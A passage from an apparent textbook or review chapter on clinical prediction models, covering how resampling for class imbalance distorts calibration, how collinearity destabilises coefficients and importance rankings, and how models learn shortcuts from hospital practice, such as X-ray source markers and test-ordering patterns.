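The broadest test on clinical data comes from Andersen and colleagues, who used ten datasets with 605,842 patients and outcome prevalences from 1.9% to 34.9%. The outcomes included undiagnosed diabetes, death from sepsis, blocked coronary arteries and low blood sugar in intensive care. The team invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the balance of the training data, and tested the results on patients who were not in that data. Every resampled dataset had equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome.

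The median change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 for SMOTE. Brier scores worsened by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method, which is a large increase for rare outcomes. In a model for death within 48 hours in intensive care, where 4.6% of the records were of patients who died, undersampling raised the Brier score from 0.034 to 0.155. Giving every patient the same 4.6% risk would have scored 0.044.

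The paper also gives a median change in AUPRC of −0.1 for under- and oversampling, but this seems to be a slip, since the individual results it lists have a median of −0.01. The supposedly unbalanced model for cardiovascular death had a calibration intercept of −3.30 before any resampling, close to what balancing a 3% outcome would produce. Its developers may already have used class weights, which could have hidden some of the harm from resampling.

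Only one model clearly benefited from rebalancing, a random forest for predicting low blood sugar. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, although its AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. The dataset had 3.7 million glucose measurements, including about 68,000 low ones, so plenty of data remained after undersampling. The original forest was also poorly calibrated, with a slope of 0.11, which undersampling improved to 0.56.

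### The case for SMOTE

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, is less critical of SMOTE. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting models (trees built in sequence, as in XGBoost) on five public datasets, and measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten bands and averaging the gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

| Training method | Calibration error | AUROC |
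|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weighting | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 |

Liu concludes that SMOTE's better ranking usually outweighs its slightly worse calibration, and that one round of Platt scaling corrects the miscalibration. Platt scaling adjusts both the intercept and the slope, using patients held back for recalibration. Liu's finding supports the suspicion that Carriero and colleagues were too pessimistic about recalibration.

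The results are weaker support for using SMOTE itself. The recalibrated SMOTE model's AUROC was no higher than the original model's, partly because holding back patients for recalibration left fewer for training. In a separate check where both models had the same amount of training data, the original had an AUROC of 0.830 and the recalibrated SMOTE model 0.802. Liu didn't recalibrate a model trained without SMOTE, so the results don't show that SMOTE was needed to achieve the low calibration error of 0.021.

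Only one of the five datasets is medical. It covers 768 Pima women, 35% of whom had diabetes. The others concern credit, income, speech sounds and yeast genes. Only the yeast data have a rare outcome (1.4%), and undersampling them raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames the small training set of about 50 cases, because a random forest trained on a random sample of the same size did just as badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and balancing. A model that had learned nothing from balanced data would predict 50% for every case and have an error of 0.486, which suggests that balancing alone could explain most of the problem.

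### Why the prevalence formula does not repair SMOTE

The label-shift formula offers a repair that requires no extra patients, but when Liu applied it to gradient boosting after SMOTE, the average calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. On the income data, the error more than doubled, from 0.035 to 0.082.

The formula assumes that patients with the event look the same in the training data as in the hospital. Undersampling keeps every real patient with the event, so this assumption holds. SMOTE adds synthetic patients who lie between real ones and therefore vary less. If it chose neighbours at random instead of nearby, the variance of each predictor among the synthetic patients would be two thirds of the real variance. A model trained on them underestimates how much patients with the event vary. Liu offers this change in the patients as a hypothesis and has not formally tested it.

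Andersen and colleagues' results suggest that the algorithm matters too. The table compares the calibration intercepts they observed with the intercept that a pure label shift would produce.

| Model | Prevalence | Expected | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
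| Death in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Undersampling shifted the predictions of all three models by about the expected amount. SMOTE did the same in logistic regression, where the formula would have corrected the average risk. In the tree-based models, SMOTE inflated the risks much less than expected, so the full correction would lower them too far. Applying it to the intensive care model would change the intercept from −0.36 to 2.67, and the true odds of death would then be about 14 times the predicted odds.

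One possible reason is that trees can learn to recognise the invented patients. A tree can single out a patient whose sex is recorded as 0.3 or whose age has six decimal places, and assign that patient a high risk without raising the predicted risk of similar real patients. Trees can isolate exact copies in a similar way, which would explain why oversampling also had a smaller effect than expected in the intensive care model. No study here has tested that explanation. A developer who has used SMOTE, or oversampling with trees, needs real patients with known outcomes to recalibrate the model.

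### An apparent success in Amsterdam

Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, reported much larger gains. They predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days for 7,570 urology patients at the OLVG hospital in Amsterdam, 10% of whom were readmitted. After SMOTE, a neural network's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The table includes ADASYN, a variant of SMOTE.

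| Algorithm | Original data | Undersampling | SMOTE, 1:1 | ADASYN, 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The paper states that the team resampled only the training data and kept an untouched test set of 2,319 patients, but also that the scores came from five-fold cross-validation "per dataset". In five-fold cross-validation, developers split the data into five parts and test on each part in turn after training on the other four. If they resample the data before splitting it, the test parts are resampled too.

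The published figures strongly suggest that the test set was balanced too. After undersampling, logistic regression had the same AUROC as before, yet the share of readmissions it caught rose from 9% to 66% and its positive predictive value rose from 53% to 70%. A model that ranks patients no better than before should catch more readmissions only by raising more false alarms. Of 100 patients who were readmitted, it would catch 66, and with a positive predictive value of 70% it would also raise about 28 false alarms. At the real prevalence, those false alarms would be among 900 patients who were not readmitted, giving a specificity of 97%, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.77. In a balanced test set, they would be among only 100 such patients, giving a specificity of 72%, which fits that AUROC well.

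Balanced test data explain the positive predictive values but not the higher AUROCs, since AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. The higher AUROCs probably come from the synthetic patients. A synthetic patient in the test set lies on a line between two real patients, at least one of whom is usually in the training set. A flexible algorithm can memorise training patients and so classify their near-copies correctly, which makes it look better at predicting readmission than it is. Logistic regression can't memorise individual patients in this way, and its AUROC didn't change after SMOTE. Undersampling creates no near-copies, and it barely changed the random forest's AUROC.

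Welvaars and colleagues acknowledge that resampling made the models overestimate risk, but argue that the models could still be useful for sorting patients into high and low risk because they discriminate so well. If the test data were resampled, the measured discrimination is not reliable evidence for that argument.

### When resampling may still be reasonable

Evidence on when these methods help is scattered across diseases and algorithms, according to *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* (Abdelhay, Shatnawi and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a review of 15 years of studies. A few uses are defensible given what is known.

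Undersampling can save computing time when there are far more event-free patients than the model needs. In the previous section's example, 100 patients with the event and 9,900 without gave a standard error of 0.25 for a log odds ratio. Keeping only 1,000 of the event-free patients raises it to 0.27, and keeping only 100 raises it to 0.42. A developer could therefore keep about ten event-free patients for each patient with the event, discarding nearly nine tenths of the data with little loss of precision, and then correct the risks with the label-shift formula. The usual 1:1 ratio throws away information for no benefit. Andersen and colleagues tested only that ratio and suggest that a milder one, such as 1:4, might distort the risks less.

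Some algorithms also perform poorly when the outcome is rare, as the support vector machine did in the simulations. If a developer has a reason to use one of these instead of logistic regression, undersampling followed by recalibration may be worth trying.

Finally, some programmes need only a ranking. A clinic that can telephone 200 patients a week will call the 200 with the highest scores, so inflated risk estimates do no harm there. Resampling is still worthwhile only if it improves the ranking, and the only fair test of that is on data that has not been resampled.

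## What do correlated predictors do to a model?

Collinearity, a strong correlation among predictors, makes it hard to determine how much each one contributes to a model's predictions. Even with plenty of events, a developer can therefore get good predictions without being able to tell which predictors are responsible for them. Collinearity is common in medical records. For example, laboratories calculate the kidneys' filtration rate from creatinine, and systolic and mean arterial pressure come from the same measurement. Predictors can also be correlated by chance in a small dataset.

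### Variance inflation

Suppose a linear regression has two predictors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with correlation $r$. Split $x_1$ into the part that $x_2$ predicts and a remainder:

$$x_1=r\,x_2+e,\qquad \text{Var}(e)=1-r^2$$

Only the remainder $e$ carries information about what $x_1$ adds to $x_2$, because the regression could attribute everything else to either predictor. With $n$ patients and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimated coefficient is therefore

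$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_1)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\text{Var}(e)}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

The last factor is the *variance inflation factor* (VIF). With more than two predictors, $r^2$ becomes the share of the variance in $x_1$ that all the other predictors together explain.

| Correlation | VIF | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
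| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 |

Analysts often treat a variance inflation factor (VIF) above 10 as high. In *Collinearity*, a review and simulation study from ecology, Dormann, Elith and colleagues found that problems begin below that level, at correlations of about 0.7.

Predictions for similar patients stay good because the errors in the two coefficients nearly cancel. If the estimate for $x_1$ is too high, the estimate for $x_2$ is usually too low by about the same amount, and most patients have similar values of both. The sum of the coefficients is well determined and their difference is not:

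$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_1+\hat\beta_2)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1+r)},\qquad \text{Var}(\hat\beta_1-\hat\beta_2)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-r)}$$

At $r=0.95$, the standard error of the difference between the two coefficients is 6.2 times that of their sum. Coefficient errors add an average variance of $2\sigma^2/n$ to predictions for patients like those in training, whatever $r$ is. For patients whose two predictors are uncorrelated, they add an average of $2\sigma^2/(n(1-r^2))$, which is about ten times as much at $r=0.95$. The VIF, $1/(1-r^2)$, is therefore also the factor by which this added variance grows if the correlation disappears.

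### Two models that agree until an assay changes

Take two blood tests with a correlation of 0.95 and two models for the same outcome, where $\alpha$ is a constant:

$$\text{Model A: log-odds}=\alpha+x_1\qquad\text{Model B: log-odds}=\alpha+2x_1-x_2$$

The log-odds from models A and B differ by $x_1-x_2$, which has a standard deviation of only 0.32. When A gives a risk of 20%, B usually gives one between 15% and 26%. If A is correct and the outcome is rare, the AUROCs are 0.76 for A and 0.75 for B, and B's calibration slope is 0.88.

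A developer with few events can't tell which model is right. For a rare outcome, the standard error of the coefficient of $x_2$ is roughly $\sqrt{\text{VIF}/\text{number of events}}$. That gives 0.64 with 25 events, so coefficients of 0 and −1 would both be plausible. With 100 events it is 0.32, which is enough to separate the two models. At a correlation of 0.99, the developer would need about five times as many events.

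Now the laboratory replaces the assay for $x_2$, and every reading rises by one standard deviation. A patient had a risk of 20% under both models, or log-odds of −1.39. Model B now gives

$$-1.39-1=-2.39,\qquad \frac{e^{-2.39}}{1+e^{-2.39}}\approx 8\%$$

Model A doesn't use $x_2$, so it still gives 20%. In a hospital that alerts at 10%, model B would no longer trigger an alert for this patient, whose health hasn't changed. Model B's AUROC would not change, because every patient's log-odds fall by the same amount.

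The correlation can also weaken while the average and spread of each test stay the same, so checking each test separately does not reveal the change. The table shows what happens to model B if model A is correct and the outcome is rare. Model A keeps a slope of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76 throughout.

| Correlation in use | Calibration slope of model B | AUROC of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
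| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

Model B still ranks patients almost as well as before, but its predictions become far too extreme. The simpler model isn't always safer, though. If model B were correct, model A's predictions would be too close to the average once the correlation disappeared, giving it a slope of 2.

Neural networks can have the same ambiguity. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes ten models for classifying skin conditions that differed only in the random starting weights of their last training stage. Accuracy differed more between the models on some skin types than it did overall. A test against random groupings suggested that chance could explain most of this extra variation, but probably not the variation in one of the darker skin types (p = 0.03, with 798 test cases).

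### When the correlation stays the same

In *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings*, Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) studied models that predict dry mouth and swallowing problems after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. The predictors include radiation doses to nearby healthy organs, and these doses are strongly correlated. They simulated patients using the means and correlations from 740 real patients treated in Groningen. The training sets had 592 patients each, with 7 to 43 predictors and 2 to 23 events per predictor. In four settings, they compared a median variance inflation factor (VIF) of 5 or 7 with one of 43. They repeated each simulation 100 times with 10,000 test patients.

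They compared eight methods. The last column shows whether stronger collinearity made the methods less consistent across training sets, both in the predictors they included and in whether each predictor raised or lowered the risk.

| Method | How it works | Less consistent with more collinearity? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic regression | Fits the training data as closely as possible | Yes |
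| Lasso | Penalises the absolute size of coefficients and sets some to zero | Yes |
| Non-negative regression | Allows no negative coefficients for radiation doses | Yes |
| Ridge | Penalises squared coefficients, which spreads weight over correlated predictors | Only with few predictors |
| Elastic net | Combines the lasso and ridge penalties | Only with few predictors |
| Principal component regression | Replaces the predictors with a few uncorrelated combinations | Only with few predictors |
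| Linear autoencoder | Similar, but chooses combinations that also predict the outcome | Only with few predictors |
| Dropout | Leaves out random predictors at each training step | Only with few predictors |

Stronger collinearity had no visible effect on the AUROC, calibration intercept or calibration slope of any method. Standard logistic regression had the worst calibration at both levels of collinearity, especially with two events per predictor. It was the only method whose coefficients moved further from their true values when collinearity increased. Leeuwenberg and colleagues recommend against using the data to choose among highly correlated predictors, since readers may conclude that the excluded ones matter less.

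The low-collinearity settings still had VIFs of 5 to 7, so the study compared moderate with extreme collinearity. More importantly, the test patients always had the same correlations as the training patients, a limitation the team acknowledges. In radiotherapy, using the model can change these correlations, because planning software may adjust doses to minimise the predicted risk of complications. If an organ's dose has a zero or negative coefficient only because of collinearity, the software may direct radiation towards that organ. Model B has the same weakness, since raising $x_2$ lowers its predicted risk.

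### Unstable risks for individual patients

Models trained on different samples from the same population can give the same patient quite different risks, even when the models perform similarly overall. Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend checking for this by rebuilding the model on at least 200 bootstrap samples and applying every version to the original patients. The spread of each patient's predictions shows how much that patient's estimated risk depends on who happened to be in the training data.

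They tried this on data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. All the models in the table had the same seven candidate predictors.

| Training data | Method | Average change in predicted risk | Example of a patient's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 patients, 2,851 deaths | Logistic regression | 0.3 points | Very narrow |
| 752 patients, 53 deaths | Lasso | 1.9 points | 40% became 20% to 60% |
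| 752 patients, 53 deaths | Random forest | 4.4 points | 10% became 0% to 50% |
| 300 patients, 21 deaths | Logistic regression | 3.2 points | 50% became 10% to 80% |

The sample of 752 met the study's own minimum size for model development. The AUROC of the lasso models stayed between about 0.74 and 0.79, so nobody could have told from it that one patient's predicted risk might be 20% or 60%.

Collinearity is only one possible cause of this instability. In a simulation with uncorrelated predictors, one useful and ten irrelevant, Riley and Collins trained 1,000 lasso models on 100 patients each. A patient whose true risk was about 50% received predictions ranging from 14% to 85%. More training data helps with or without collinearity, but collinearity increases the amount needed to estimate each coefficient precisely.

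The bootstrap check can also miss differences between models like A and B. It applies the models to the original patients, whose correlated predictors still move together, so the models' predictions would be similar. A developer could look for these differences by raising one predictor by a standard deviation in every record and comparing the predictions again.

### When the correlation changes

A change in correlation can alter the AUROC even when every coefficient is correct. The variance of the log-odds for two standardised predictors is

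$$\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+2r\beta_1\beta_2$$

If two predictors both raise the risk, a stronger positive correlation between them spreads patients' risks further apart and makes the patients easier to rank. Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017), in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, simulated populations of 100,000 in which 20% had the disease. When each predictor multiplied the odds by 1.5 per standard deviation, raising the correlation from −0.2 to 0.4 increased the AUROC from 0.639 to 0.676. When one predictor multiplied the odds by 1.5 and the other by 0.8, raising the correlation from −0.1 to 0.4 lowered the AUROC from 0.632 to 0.603.

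These changes in correlation are a form of covariate shift, so a correct model would stay calibrated and need no repair, although Kundu and colleagues didn't test calibration. Model B, by contrast, failed because its coefficients were wrong from the start and the correlation had hidden the error.

Clinical examples with measured changes in correlation are rare. *Development and temporal prospective validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides one, for a model that uses four quality-of-life scores to identify depressive symptoms in patients admitted with a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The correlations between the scores were 0.28 to 0.62 in 304 patients admitted from September 2023 to February 2025, and 0.63 to 0.85 in 120 patients admitted to the same hospital in late 2025.

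The AUROC was 0.866 in both the training patients and the new ones, but the calibration slope in the new patients was 0.76. Overfitting could explain all of this miscalibration without the changed correlations, because bootstrap validation on the training patients had already given a slope of 0.77. The share of patients with depressive symptoms had also fallen from 40% to 25%, and the average quality-of-life scores had risen.

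The instability of the coefficients is easier to see. When Zhou and colleagues refitted the model with a light ridge penalty, the coefficient for overall quality of life was −0.91 in the earlier patients and +1.00 in the later ones. Yet patients with a better quality of life had fewer depressive symptoms in both periods, with simple correlations of −0.39 and −0.35. Only 30 of the later patients had depressive symptoms, so chance and collinearity together could easily reverse the sign. If a hospital retrained the model on the later patients, it would predict a higher risk when a patient reported a better quality of life and the other scores stayed the same.

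### Which remedies help?

The usual remedies all make model B less likely, but they differ in which model they produce instead. The table shows the results of applying them to the two blood tests, with weights that sum to 1 for simplicity. Model A is correct, so the patient's true risk is still 20% after the new assay raises $x_2$ by one standard deviation.

| Remedy | Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Predicted risk after the assay change |
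|---|---|---|
| None (model B) | 2 and −1 | 8% |
| Drop $x_2$ | 1 and 0 | 20% |
| Drop $x_1$ | 0 and 1 | 40% |
| Ridge with a strong penalty | 0.5 and 0.5 | 29% |
| Lasso | Usually one near 1, the other near 0 | 20% to 40% |
| Elastic net | Between ridge and lasso | 20% to 40% |
| First principal component only | 0.5 and 0.5 | 29% |

Dropping a predictor completely protects the model from changes in how a laboratory measures that predictor. But the remaining predictor's weight then also reflects the effect of the dropped one. If both tests truly had a weight of 0.5, a model with only $x_1$ would give it a weight of 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.975. If the correlation then disappeared, that weight would be nearly twice as large as it should be. Dropping a predictor is therefore safest when there is a medical reason to think it has no effect of its own.

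Ridge avoids large weights of opposite sign on correlated predictors, so a change in one predictor harms the predictions less. Lasso also makes opposite weights unlikely, but its objective is almost the same however a positive total weight is split between the predictors. Small chance differences in the training data can then determine which predictor lasso keeps, which explains the unstable selection that Leeuwenberg and colleagues found.

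Dormann and colleagues tested how well methods predict when the correlations between predictors change. They trained 23 methods on simulated datasets of 1,000 cases, with 20 predictors in four correlated clusters and one separate predictor. Most methods predicted well when the test data had the same correlations as the training data, and slightly stronger or weaker correlations usually did little harm. All the methods did worse when the correlations disappeared. Ridge, lasso and dropping one of each highly correlated pair were among the best methods, while principal component regression was no better than ordinary regression. They didn't test the elastic net.

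Principal component regression does little to protect a model when the correlations between predictors change. It usually discards the small differences between correlated predictors, along with any evidence of which one matters. Its coefficients look stable, but its predictions still depend on the predictors staying correlated. Ridge regression also tends to divide weight equally among correlated predictors, but strong evidence for one of them can outweigh the penalty.

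The simulations by Dormann and colleagues may overstate how well dropping predictors and lasso work. In four of the five simulated relationships, the outcome depended on at most one predictor per cluster, so keeping only one was the right choice. The outcome also had little random noise, which makes the right predictor easier to find than in a hospital dataset with a few dozen events. For medical models, ridge looks like the better default when nobody knows which predictor matters.

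Another approach weakens the correlation in the training data by giving extra weight to cases in which the predictors disagree. In simulations in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (2019), the predictions of other methods quickly got worse as the correlations in the test data moved away from those in training, while reweighting gave more stable results. However, when the correlation is strong, few patients have predictors that disagree, so the model depends heavily on those few. None of these remedies can replace medical knowledge of why the predictors vary together and whether that is likely to change.

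### Why importance rankings mislead

Hospitals often want to know which predictors a model relies on, but correlation makes the usual measures hard to interpret. *Permutation importance* shuffles one predictor among patients and records how much worse the predictions become. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that in a linear model, shuffling a standardised predictor with coefficient $\beta$ increases the expected squared error by $2\beta^2$ per patient. On the log-odds scale, this gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ importances of 2 and 0 in model A, but 8 and 2 in model B. Both results describe the fitted equations accurately, but hospitals can learn little about the illness from them, since the two models make nearly the same predictions.

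Shuffling creates combinations of values that never occurred in training, and the importance scores of more flexible models then depend on their arbitrary predictions for those combinations. Hooker and Mentch give the example of shuffling pregnancy in a model that also includes sex, which produces pregnant men. In their simulations, random forests and neural networks ranked two predictors with a correlation of 0.9 above three others with the same true effect, while linear models ranked all five equally.

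Another measure of importance is the accuracy lost when a predictor is removed and the model is refitted. *Feature Importance* (2023) shows that in a linear model this loss equals $\beta^2$ times the part of the predictor's variance that the other predictors can't explain, or $\beta^2(1-r^2)$ in the example. If model A is correct, $x_1$ is the only test that matters, but it scores only 0.10 because $x_2$ can replace it. With perfect correlation, both tests would score zero. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) confirms that collinearity shrinks this measure but not permutation importance in linear models. Shuffling a predictor only among patients with similar values of the others avoids impossible combinations, but according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), it underestimates importance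 for the same reason as refitting.

*Shapley values*, which hospitals usually meet through the SHAP software, divide one patient's prediction among the predictors. Each predictor receives its average contribution over all the orders in which one could reveal the patient's values to the model. The result depends on how the calculation fills in values it has not yet revealed. The *interventional* version draws them without regard to the known values, while the *conditional* version draws values that fit the known ones. For a patient with $x_1=x_2=1.6$, both models give log-odds 1.6 above average, but they divide this total very differently:

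| Model | Interventional: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Conditional: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6, 0 | 0.84, 0.76 |
| B | 3.2, −1.6 | 0.92, 0.68 |

The conditional version assigns $x_2$ a value of 0.76 in model A, even though model A doesn't use $x_2$. If $x_2$ is added first, the expected value of $x_1$ is about 0.95 × 1.6 = 1.52, and $x_2$ gets credit for that amount. If $x_2$ is added second, it gets no credit, so the average is 0.76. This version also makes the two models look alike and hides model B's sensitivity to the new assay. The interventional version shows that sensitivity, but it requires evaluating the model on unlikely combinations of feature values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticises both versions and notes that someone could manipulate the interventional version by changing a model's predictions for such combinations.

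Importance rankings can mislead when predictors are correlated. Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, predicted slow walking, weak grip or poor balance in 1,961 Mexican adults. Body mass index ranked only 12th of 20 predictors by SHAP, with a bootstrap interval from 8th to 20th. But height, weight and the product of body mass index and age were all in the top five, so the model had the same information in other forms. The low rank is therefore not good evidence that body mass index hardly matters, because it depends on how the model divided credit among these predictors.

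*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns of the same problem with creatinine and estimated filtration rate. By contrast, *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* calls its SHAP ranking "invulnerable" to collinearity because the method averages over all orderings. The table shows that averaging doesn't remove the problem.

A simple check is to refit the model without one predictor from each correlated pair. *Development of a machine learning-based classification model for diabetic foot* reports that this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02, although white-cell and neutrophil counts had both ranked high by SHAP. The paper concludes that the two counts probably reflected one inflammatory process. If two correlated predictors in a deployed model have large interventional contributions of opposite sign, like the 3.2 and −1.6 in model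 B, that is a reason to test what happens when only one of them changes.

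## When does a model predict from hospital practice instead of illness?

A model predicts from hospital practice when it relies on traces of what staff did, where they did it or what equipment they used. Researchers call this a *shortcut*. Shortcuts are a form of the correlated-predictor problem, because signs of illness and traces of routine vary together in the training data and a model can use either. When the routine changes, the traces no longer predict the illness reliably, even if the illness has not changed.

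### How practice becomes correlated with the outcome

A causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, shows where these associations come from. Suppose an infection causes a fever and can also cause death. The diagram has arrows from infection to both, so fever predicts death wherever the infection causes fever.

A doctor notices that the patient looks unwell, suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test. The order also predicts death, but the infection leads to it only through the doctor's judgement. If the hospital starts testing everyone on admission, as in the earlier lactate example, the order stops depending on that judgement and no longer helps predict death.

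A diagnosis can affect a patient's outcome through the treatment it leads to, as well as through the illness itself. If hospitals send patients with a dangerous diagnosis to intensive care, and that care saves them, the diagnosis looks safe for as long as such patients keep getting that care.

The hospital can be a common cause of how a medical image looks and how likely the patient is to be ill, through its equipment and the patients it sees. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of breast cancer slides that look pink at one hospital and purple at another. If the first hospital mainly screened healthy people and the second mainly treated cancer, a model could tell cancer from healthy tissue by colour. Neither colour nor cancer causes the other, so the association would fail at a third hospital or after a change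 of stain. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other documented shortcuts, including the make of an MRI scanner, surgical ink on the skin, and the left and right markers on X-rays.

### Recognising the hospital from an X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, using 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. Part of the difference arose because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports marked pneumonia as present even when the radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility.

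A pneumonia model trained on chest images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two systems combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUROC was also lower within each training system, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it. The combined figure is higher because many of these pairs compare a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free patient from NIH, and a model can rank those correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

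A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but it didn't need them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

A model for a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they reviewed the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

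Zech and colleagues built five datasets to test whether the pneumonia models used the hospital's identity. Each dataset had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC at the same hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
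|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model seemed to perform on images from the same hospitals, but its performance on images from Indiana did not improve. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The gap between the last two columns was still statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

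### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in the United States that tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who were safe to treat at home. One method, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to send them home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

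Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one of the datasets. The logistic regression model had learned that asthma was protective, and the team assumed that the networks had too. They could have corrected this in the networks, but they had no way of knowing what similar patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma.

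Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analysed 14,199 of the pneumonia patients with a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each predictor and a few for pairs of predictors. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect these conditions also led to earlier or more aggressive care. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly higher than a random forest's 0.846, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy.

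A developer can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing a curve, but only once somebody notices the problem. Any doctor would doubt that asthma is protective. If good treatment had only made asthma look less dangerous than it is, the curve would still have shown asthma raising the risk, as doctors expect, and the error would have been much easier to miss.

### What a test order reveals

The pneumonia data also recorded a blood urea test as 0 when nobody had ordered it, and the model gave those patients a lower risk. Doctors probably skip the test when a patient looks healthy. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured this effect for 272 laboratory tests, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict whether each patient would be alive three years later.

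Simply having had a test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Tested patients were more likely to die in the case of 211 tests and less likely to die in the case of the other 22, which included cholesterol and other tests typical of routine check-ups.

The timing mattered as well, as the results for white blood cell counts show:

| Result | When the test was ordered | Three-year survival |
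|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Abnormally high | 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% |
| Abnormally high | At least a year after the last one | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order a blood count at 4 a.m. unless they are worried, so the timing of a test can help predict survival. Of the 174 tests that improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, 118 predicted survival better from their timing than from their results. The models were deliberately simple, using one type of test at a time and no diagnoses, so these figures don't show how much timing would add to a full model.

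Sicker patients also have more data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that, among 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, those in class 4 on the anaesthetists' health scale had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in class 1, the healthiest. A developer who excludes patients with incomplete records therefore trains the model on a sicker population.

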